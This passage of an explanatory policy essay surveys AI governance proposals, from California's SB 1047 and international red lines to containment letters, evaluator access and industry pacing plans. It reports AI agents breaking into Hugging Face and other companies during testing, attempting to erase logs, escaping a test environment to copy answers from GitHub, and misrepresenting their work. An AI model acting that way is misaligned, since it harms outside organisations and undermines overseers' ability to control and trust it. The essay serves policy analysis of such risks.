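
In August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's political leaders in support of the bill. They considered it the minimum for effective regulation, and light compared with the risks. Companies would assess their own risks and would not need a licence or permission to train or release a model. Bengio and Russell had asked the US Senate for considerably stricter rules. Hinton thought California was a natural place to start because so much of the industry had grown up there.

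Three researchers of similar standing opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, created ImageNet, an image collection that helped start the boom in neural networks. She argued that developers can't foresee every use of a model and shouldn't have to answer for what other people do with it. She also expected the shutdown requirement to discourage people from building on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and thought academic research would suffer.

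Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, argued that the law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. An electric motor can drive a blender or guide a bomb, and nobody can build one that works only in blenders. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published open models and also opposed the bill. He thought developers would stop releasing technology if they were liable for its misuse, and he considered the existential risk that motivated the bill imaginary.

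Ng's argument works well for many present harms. If a bank uses AI to refuse loans on racial grounds, regulators can hold the bank responsible for that use. The argument works less well if a system causes damage before it has any customers. In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to erase the records of their actions, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). No rule about applications would have covered this, but SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in within 72 hours of learning about it.

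Li and LeCun had a stronger point about liability. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nobody would misuse a model. But no court had decided what reasonable care means for frontier AI, so a developer could not have been sure in advance that it had done enough.

### Which developers the rules should cover

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it applied the same standards to models whether or not they were used in high-risk settings.

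Developers could have checked before training whether a model would meet SB 1047's thresholds, as with MIRI's limits, but falling training costs would soon have made the thresholds outdated. By Bengio and colleagues' figures, chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times more efficient, which together reduce the cost of training by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, someone could reproduce a $100 million model for about $29 million after one year and $2.3 million after three. If the original was dangerous, the cheaper copy would be too, but SB 1047 would not have covered it. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation.

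A capability threshold avoids this problem, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold, and testing every small model would be expensive and mostly pointless. A law could use both a computing threshold and a capability threshold, requiring developers to test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and basing any further obligations on the results. It would still miss small models with unexpected dangerous abilities, though probably fewer of them if regulators lowered the computing threshold as training became more efficient.

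Open models are harder to fit into any of these schemes. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards with some further training. The final version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which answers much of Li's concern about shutdowns. But developers still had to consider what others might do with a modified copy. If a model was dangerous enough, the only way to comply might have been not to publish its weights.

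Bengio had accepted this consequence in his testimony. He wanted only licensed organisations to have access to the most advanced trained models, and he wanted to require a substantial share of those organisations to work for the public benefit, so that a few companies wouldn't hold all the power. Russell doubted that such restrictions would hold, because he considered policing the spread of software "essentially impossible". He suggested building computers that run software only with proof that it is safe. At first the proof might be only a digital signature from an authorised producer, which web browsers already check for. This would address the spread of copies, but it would change how all computers work and give great influence to whoever authorises the producers.

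SB 1047 would not have applied to most small developers, because few of them can spend $100 million on training. Russell points out that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet around 50,000 new restaurants open each year. His comparison shows that licensing need not stop people from starting businesses, but a safety case for a frontier model would cost far more than a restaurant's paperwork.

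The more serious risk to small companies was indirect. Many start-ups and university groups build on open models that large companies pay to train. If the bill had led Meta to stop publishing its best models, these groups would have lost access to models they could not afford to train themselves. Supporters thought reasonable precautions would not have this effect, but the bill was vetoed before that could be tested.

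### What Hinton and Bengio asked of governments in late 2026

In September 2026 Hinton privately briefed members of the US Congress. When they asked how long they had to act, he answered "maybe a year, but not much more than a year", NDTV Profit reports. He said AI was now designing better AI and that development needed to slow down.

By November, Hinton had a more specific proposal. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes his call for an authority like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a medicine. Before releasing a model, AI companies would have to give the authority very good statistical evidence that the model does more good than harm. Hinton compared the alternative, in which people sue after the damage, to thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects.

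The comparison with medicines explains why proof should come before release, but proof would be harder to produce for AI. A drug trial measures the effect of one drug on one condition, whereas a general-purpose model has millions of uses, and adding up the good and harm in all of them would be very difficult. Statistics are also of little use for estimating the risk of a disaster that has never happened. And a check before release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the agents did their damage during testing. In *Science*, Hinton and his co-authors proposed giving auditors access much earlier, which would fit that case better.

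On 13 November Hinton joined an informal meeting of European Union leaders in Dublin, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir"* (2026). Two days earlier he had said he would tell a group of government leaders about a warning from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano thought AI might take control from people within three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports that Hinton also supported a plan from Finland's president and 32 other countries for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and common standards.

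Bengio's requests that autumn were more general than his 2023 list. In *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026), he calls for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards, and insists that every company, especially the American ones that dominate the industry, must comply with future limits. In October he and Hinton also signed the scientists' letter on containment.

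Bengio was fairly optimistic that governments would act. He compared the situation to early 2020, when they moved quickly once they understood the danger of Covid-19, according to Digi24's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că reglementarea AI se apropie de un punct*. He also rejected the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that a slowdown would cost the leading companies money. However, the pandemic is an awkward precedent because governments acted only after people had begun to die. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing* reports that Hinton thinks regulation may require a serious incident. Rules with capability triggers would not be of much use unless they were in force before such an incident.

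US President Trump prefers to let AI companies regulate themselves and could veto a federal law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting might win enough votes to override a veto. Wiblin expects a strong standalone AI law to be much harder to pass.

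## The case for international limits and a shared oversight body

Governments can inspect or fine companies in their own territory but can't send inspectors into laboratories abroad, while AI models and the attacks they carry out cross borders. According to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, models under development at American companies gained access to Australian government websites. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a test environment built on a British government framework and copied the answers to its test from GitHub.

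A country with strict AI rules may lose business to one without them, so each country has a reason to wait for others to act first. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, once said that Canada wouldn't regulate AI alone because that would be a "waste of time", CKOM reports.

Some researchers therefore want governments to agree on common limits and create a body to oversee them. MIRI's draft treaty is a very strict plan of this kind. Hinton and Bengio have signed three milder appeals, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, none of which asks companies to stop all frontier training.

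### The Venice statement

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series run by a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI. An earlier meeting in Beijing had drawn up red lines, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) summarises in *AI could soon be beyond our control*: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The Venice meeting was about how to enforce these red lines, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

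The signatories included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, recalls the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked scientists from East and West to warn of nuclear war. Scientists can hold such talks when their governments are barely speaking, but they can't commit their governments to anything. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, however, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, credits unofficial dialogues like the Beijing one with informing later official negotiations.

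In an interview carried by Portside, Johns Hopkins University professor Gillian Hadfield asked "who are you going to call?" if someone detects models starting to improve themselves. To fill that gap, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed that each state first set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would write a global contingency plan together, and an international body would make sure that every state adopted three basic measures: model registration, disclosure and tripwires.

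Registration means developers tell their national authority which advanced models they have, so that officials know whom to contact in an emergency. Disclosure means giving the authority details about each model, such as what it can do and what safety tests have found. A tripwire works like a capability trigger in that people have to act when an agreed warning sign appears.

The scientists wanted warning thresholds set somewhat below the red lines. If the red line is a model copying itself to outside computers without permission, the threshold might be a model that can steal a password and copy its own weights but can't yet rent a server to run them. The developer would have to report such a model to the national authority, which could alert other countries and require independent experts to approve a safety case before training continued. Models below the threshold would need only limited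 testing.

In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe. They suggested that states enforce the rules by making access to their markets depend on compliance. This could work well against a company with many foreign customers, but it would do little about a model that anyone can download for free.

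States would also need to check each other's claims. IDAIS lists independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips as ways to do this. Much of this still had to be developed, so the scientists proposed international funds for research on safety and verification. These funds would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. The plan's long-term enforcement therefore depends on technology that may not be ready in time.

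### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines that are "operational" and backed by "robust enforcement mechanisms" by then. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the heads of those companies did not. In *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, Jackson (2025) thinks the crucial difference from earlier letters, which Altman, Amodei and Musk signed, is that this one demands binding rules.

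The organisers, the non-profits French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, give examples of possible red lines but don't endorse any. Some would forbid abuses that already happen, such as social scoring, mass surveillance, AI systems posing as people, and the generation of child sexual abuse material. Others concern dangers that are mostly still to come, such as systems that nobody can shut down. Others would ban letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, as well as weapons that kill without meaningful human control. This mixture lets people who disagree about which risks come first support the same appeal.

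The red lines that are easiest to agree on can be very hard to check. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, but neither country is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its launch systems. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but mass surveillance continues.

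Other examples need much more precise wording. One would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This could cover any system able to do so if nobody stopped it, which might include some current models. Or it could cover only systems that act without permission, and a company could then comply by granting it. The organisers leave such choices to scientists and diplomats. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, wants elected representatives to take part, because how much risk to accept is a judgement for society (IPU).

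The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a clearer list. By the end of the year, they wanted either a UN resolution inviting treaty negotiations or a group of willing countries to start them. Even if everything had gone to plan, governments would only have started negotiating a treaty by the letter's deadline for having limits in operation.

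After the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months and made contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They were encouraged that participants kept naming the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety. But in their account of the campaign's progress, they mention no new agreement between governments on what to forbid.

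In September 2026, Canada, Germany, South Africa and 17 other countries issued a joint statement at the UN asking states to "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Exploring an institution falls well short of agreeing on prohibitions. On 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, would not say whether even a milder international board was certain to go ahead (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). With four weeks left, governments were almost certain to miss the end-of-year deadline.

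### The October 2026 letter on containment

The letter that Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed on 13 October 2026 is much narrower. It followed several incidents in which AI models being tested broke into other organisations' computers. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Canadian technology news site BetaKit that he and the other drafters had consulted people in AI and security. More than 400 scientists from 34 countries signed, and InfoCom counted 499 names by 19 October.

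dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reproduces the three recommendations. The first is that organisations developing, deploying or testing cyber-capable models, meaning models able to find and exploit weaknesses in software, should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems". They should "initially default to air gapping", which means cutting the computers off from the internet and other unsecured networks.

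An air gap protects outsiders even if nobody understands a model's goals. It isn't perfect, because people still carry data in and out. The Stuxnet computer worm reached Iran's nuclear centrifuges, which were not connected to the internet, probably on a USB stick. An air gap also makes a model much less useful. A model that defends a company's network has to be connected to that network, and most customers want AI agents that can use the web.

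The second recommendation is for governments and experts to deal with this problem by establishing an international body. It would standardise safety methods that, unlike air gapping, "allow for greater access outside the sandbox" (an isolated test environment). Developers would start by keeping models disconnected and could give them more access as the standards improved. The scientists want access decisions to reflect how poorly anyone can predict a model's behaviour, but acknowledge that finding the right balance is a major challenge.

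The third recommendation would require organisations to report security incidents involving a containment failure to the body, which would eventually make them public. One of the summer's incidents shows why this could matter. When Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, it found that its Claude models had broken into three companies. Two of the three learned about it from Anthropic and might otherwise never have known. Delaying publication would give everyone time to fix the weaknesses a model had exploited, but the recommendation sets no limit on the delay, so a company could argue for a very long one.

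The scientists admit that better security could have prevented some of the incidents. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". LeCun, who did not sign, also attributes the incidents mainly to poor engineering. But the recommendations make sense whether the main fault lay with the model or the sandbox, because a record of failures would help engineers in either case.

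### Inspectors, panels and accident investigators

Supporters of an international body usually model it on an existing one. The organisers of the red lines call suggest a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would develop standard auditing methods and independently check that AI systems from any country stayed within the red lines.

The IAEA's inspectors measure a country's nuclear material and compare the result with its records to check that none has gone into weapons. Uranium and plutonium are scarce and radioactive, and enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and inspectors could count them. But whether a model can hack into a power station depends on its weights, which anyone with access can copy onto a hard drive. Inspectors would have to test the model to find out what it can do.

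The nuclear system also relies on exempting the five recognised nuclear powers from compulsory inspections. They choose which of their sites to open, while countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept inspections. The same exemption would defeat the purpose of AI inspections, because the most important sites are in two of those powers, the United States and China. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration was even blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

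The organisers of the red lines call also cite the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, but that total excludes any weapons that countries hid. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Biology is the more worrying comparison for AI because the same laboratory can do both useful and dangerous work.

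**A scientific panel.** The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research so that governments can start from the same facts. AI already has a similar review, the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and its second full edition came out in 2026. It assesses evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to manage those risks, but it doesn't recommend policies. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, sees the report as a way for countries without frontier companies to contribute. The UN has also created a scientific panel on AI, which Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* likens to the IPCC.

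A panel like this could help decide whether scientists broadly agree that a kind of AI is safe, a question that the Statement on Superintelligence leaves open. It wouldn't verify what any particular company was doing. The IPCC takes five years or more to complete each full assessment, while a new AI model can be out of date within months. Climate scientists also publish most of their measurements, whereas the best evidence about unreleased AI models belongs to the companies that make them. Decades of IPCC reports have not stopped emissions from rising, so agreement on the facts may not produce action.

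Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed the October letter, compares the proposed body to independent air accident investigators, whose findings help the whole industry (UA.News, *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*). In April 2024, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had already asked for AI incidents to be reported like plane crashes (PYMNTS, *Former OpenAI Board Member Says AI Needs Reporting Mechanism, Auditors*).

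Investigators of this kind would use a model's logs to establish what went wrong, much as crash investigators use flight recorders. They would depend on someone reporting the incident, and an AI company might hide a containment failure or never notice it, whereas an airline can hardly hide a crash. A model might also tamper with the logs, as OpenAI's agents tried to do after breaking into Hugging Face. Lessons from one aircraft can apply to the same design for decades, but developers replace AI models so quickly that some findings would soon be useless. Lessons about sandboxes and passwords would probably last longer.

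Accident reports suit incidents like today's break-ins, most of which did limited damage. Advocates of a halt worry more about a first failure that nobody survives, so they would also want measures to prevent one.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon discussed the idea with ministers from the other G7 countries in September 2026. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the board would evaluate models before release to check that they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do. The plan might also include incident reporting, so it could cover much of what the October letter asks for.

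Evaluating individual models would go further than the Financial Stability Board's work on banks. That board cannot punish banks and relies on national regulators to carry out its recommendations. The United States has bank regulators with strong powers, but no federal law specifically governs frontier models. A technology board could therefore find a serious problem in an American model that no American regulator has clear authority to address.

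Accident investigation fits the October letter best of these models and is the easiest to start, because countries could share reports while keeping different laws. Walsh makes this point in Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). Aviation already works roughly this way. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* credits the International Civil Aviation Organization, founded in 1944, with replacing differing national rules with a common framework, but national agencies still license airlines and investigate crashes.

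### Do governments need a new body?

Four days before the October letter came out, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Reuters that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems, according to CNA. Her position is somewhat persuasive because the Act already exists, carries large fines and applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so it can influence developers in California without a treaty.

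However, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. It also doesn't cover developers that do no business in Europe, even if their models attack a European hospital. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has promised to work with Canada and others on model evaluation, early warnings and AI security. Even if the Act is sufficient as law within Europe, it could still leave Europeans dependent on information from abroad.

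American opposition is a more serious obstacle. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A year earlier, Transformer had predicted that American opposition would keep the red lines call from having much effect on policy. Before he began promoting Canada's board, Solomon said that international constraints had not worked, that there were "lots of leakages", and that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints.

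The organisers of the red lines call reply that willing countries can start without the great powers, as they did with the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine treaty. An AI treaty without the countries that build most frontier models would have the same weakness. Its members could still set common conditions for selling AI in their markets, which would put some pressure on American companies whatever their government's position. The United States and China may also be less opposed to limits than they were, since Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails at their 2026 summit.

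*AI Red Lines*, a research agenda for the campaign, lists what to do if the plan fails among its open questions. The Venice proposals suggest one answer, because national authorities could start registering models and sharing incident reports before governments agree on any prohibition.

Some critics worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September when Amodei asked for looser antitrust law so that companies could cooperate on safety. He accused a few Silicon Valley firms of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them" and warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

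Gomez was criticising coordination among companies, so an international body answerable to governments would meet part of his objection. The October letter calls for consultation with governments and a wide range of AI and security experts, and the Venice statement proposes that governments and philanthropists fund verification research to keep it independent. But such a body would need staff who understand frontier models, and many people with that knowledge work for the companies it would oversee.

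## The case from inside the AI companies for a slower pace

Some people who build frontier AI think it is advancing too fast, but they continue to build it. They want the leading companies to slow down together instead of stopping one at a time. The most prominent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

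His main reason is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. He is especially worried that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He also thinks a company at the front can improve the whole industry by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

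Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If one slows alone, it loses customers and researchers, and the dangerous AI arrives anyway. If its rival slows, it can gain a lead by carrying on. Both companies therefore race, because each does better by racing whatever the other does.

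If executives accepted that a race to build uncontrollable AI is not worth winning, their companies would slow down once they were sure their rivals had done the same. These companies would mainly need a way to check on each other. If some companies would cheat for profit, someone would also have to punish them.

Every company, including the least careful, can use the argument for staying in the race. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still set an example from second place.

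### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 names. The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

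The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development, which they said the world lacks today. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the letter doesn't call for anyone to stop or pause. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare for a slowdown later.

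Signing therefore required little sacrifice, since an employee could sign and then go back to training the next model. The signatories were also a small minority of the companies' staff, though most people at Google and Meta don't work on frontier models. But they had seen unreleased systems that outside researchers had not, and many stood to gain financially from rapid progress.

### The intelligence explosion paper

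The signatories were particularly worried about AI that improves AI. On 28 September, Hinton and Bengio joined Pachocki, Clark and 18 others in explaining the danger at length. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that years of progress might soon take months or less. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the researchers wrote in a personal capacity.

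Chan and colleagues begin with figures from the companies. Between January 2025 and May 2026, AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits to over 80 percent. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the research and development figures, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems still misrepresent their work and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

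Only thousands of people work on AI research at the frontier companies. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches the level of an expert, one company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Those systems would make AI software more efficient, so the same computers could run even more of them.

Whether this speeds up or slows down depends partly on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Economists measure that with *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If *r* were 1.5, doubling the total research would make software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips could run about 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of total research would need twice as much work but take about 30 percent less time. If *r* were exactly 1, each doubling would take as long as the last, and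 below 1 each would take longer.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

But other constraints might well prevent an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot drive an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though nobody knows whether they must. Training runs can take three months or more, some tasks may be hard to automate, and the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Chan and colleagues admit that their evidence is preliminary and that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start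 an explosion.

They are also unsure how much an explosion would change outside the laboratories, because a new medicine would still need trials and a new factory would still need building. But they think AI could create threats faster than people can build defences. A virus spreads by itself, for example, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. If people stopped doing the research, they might lose the expertise to notice a fault in an AI system, and the system could pass that fault on to its successor. Whichever company or government led the explosion might become too powerful for courts, voters or other states to restrain.

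The paper's requests are much firmer than the July letter's. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing and how they divide spending between people and computers. These reports would help outsiders estimate *r* much more accurately. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, lists possible constraints, such as a speed limit on capabilities and a way to shut down high-stakes experiments. Governments would also prepare international agreements to slow progress if needed, and emergency plans for a loss of control. The researchers disagree about much else, but they agree that governments have to prepare beforehand, because an explosion could be over before a legislature passed a bill.

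### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, two weeks before the paper, Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

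He still thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the 2023 letter also asked for regulators, audits and tracking of computing power. Governments could have worked on those during a pause without waiting for better models.

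Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much as if they were employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

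Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would take the first step too. Musk posted "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address the risk of a model escaping during testing.

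Amodei's plan calls for coordinating with China while denying it advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The chip restrictions would protect the American lead, so the US could slow down with less risk of falling behind, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to doubt his motives. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times* calling the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, and reports that President Trump also rejected a slowdown.

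In his November essay, Amodei proposed national legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, and pace frontier development as a whole. Zvi notes that Amodei meant these measures as a minimum and opposed any broad federal override of state laws.

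Much of this resembles the plan that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues drew up in 2023. The speed limit is newer, and it is harder to write into law because someone has to decide what to measure and then measure it inside the companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its unreleased models and records, much like the on-site auditors in Bengio and Hinton's 2023 plan. The evaluator can check how the company trained a model and whether staff followed its safety rules. Companies that agreed to slow down would need such evidence that their rivals had too.

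On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had let in six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They are not allowed to see customer data, confidential legal advice or, generally, details of how Anthropic designs its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears the designs could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

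METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. The companies have real secrets to protect,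 but a report's readers may need to know them. For example, an unusual training method might explain why a model cheats.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors' team members and chooses which staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic. But OpenAI itself concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. Zvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise.

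Apollo's terms show how such limits work. When an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers would know that something was missing, but they might not be able to tell how serious it was.

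Even with full access, small teams can miss a lot. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Mother Jones reports that three outside investigators, two of them from METR, had earlier faced so much material at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, found the agents' work often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

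Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for the government, so a bank cannot choose or dismiss them, and the government can order the bank to change. Even so, American examiners found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023 and did not make it fix them in time. METR can report a problem at Anthropic, but it has no legal power to make the company act.

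### OpenAI's proposed speedometer

Late in 2026 Pachocki proposed a way to measure how fast companies are advancing. Before developers teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems, they train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text and code. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that the quality of these predictions is the best guide to a model's underlying intelligence. Researchers measure that quality with perplexity, and a lower score means better predictions.

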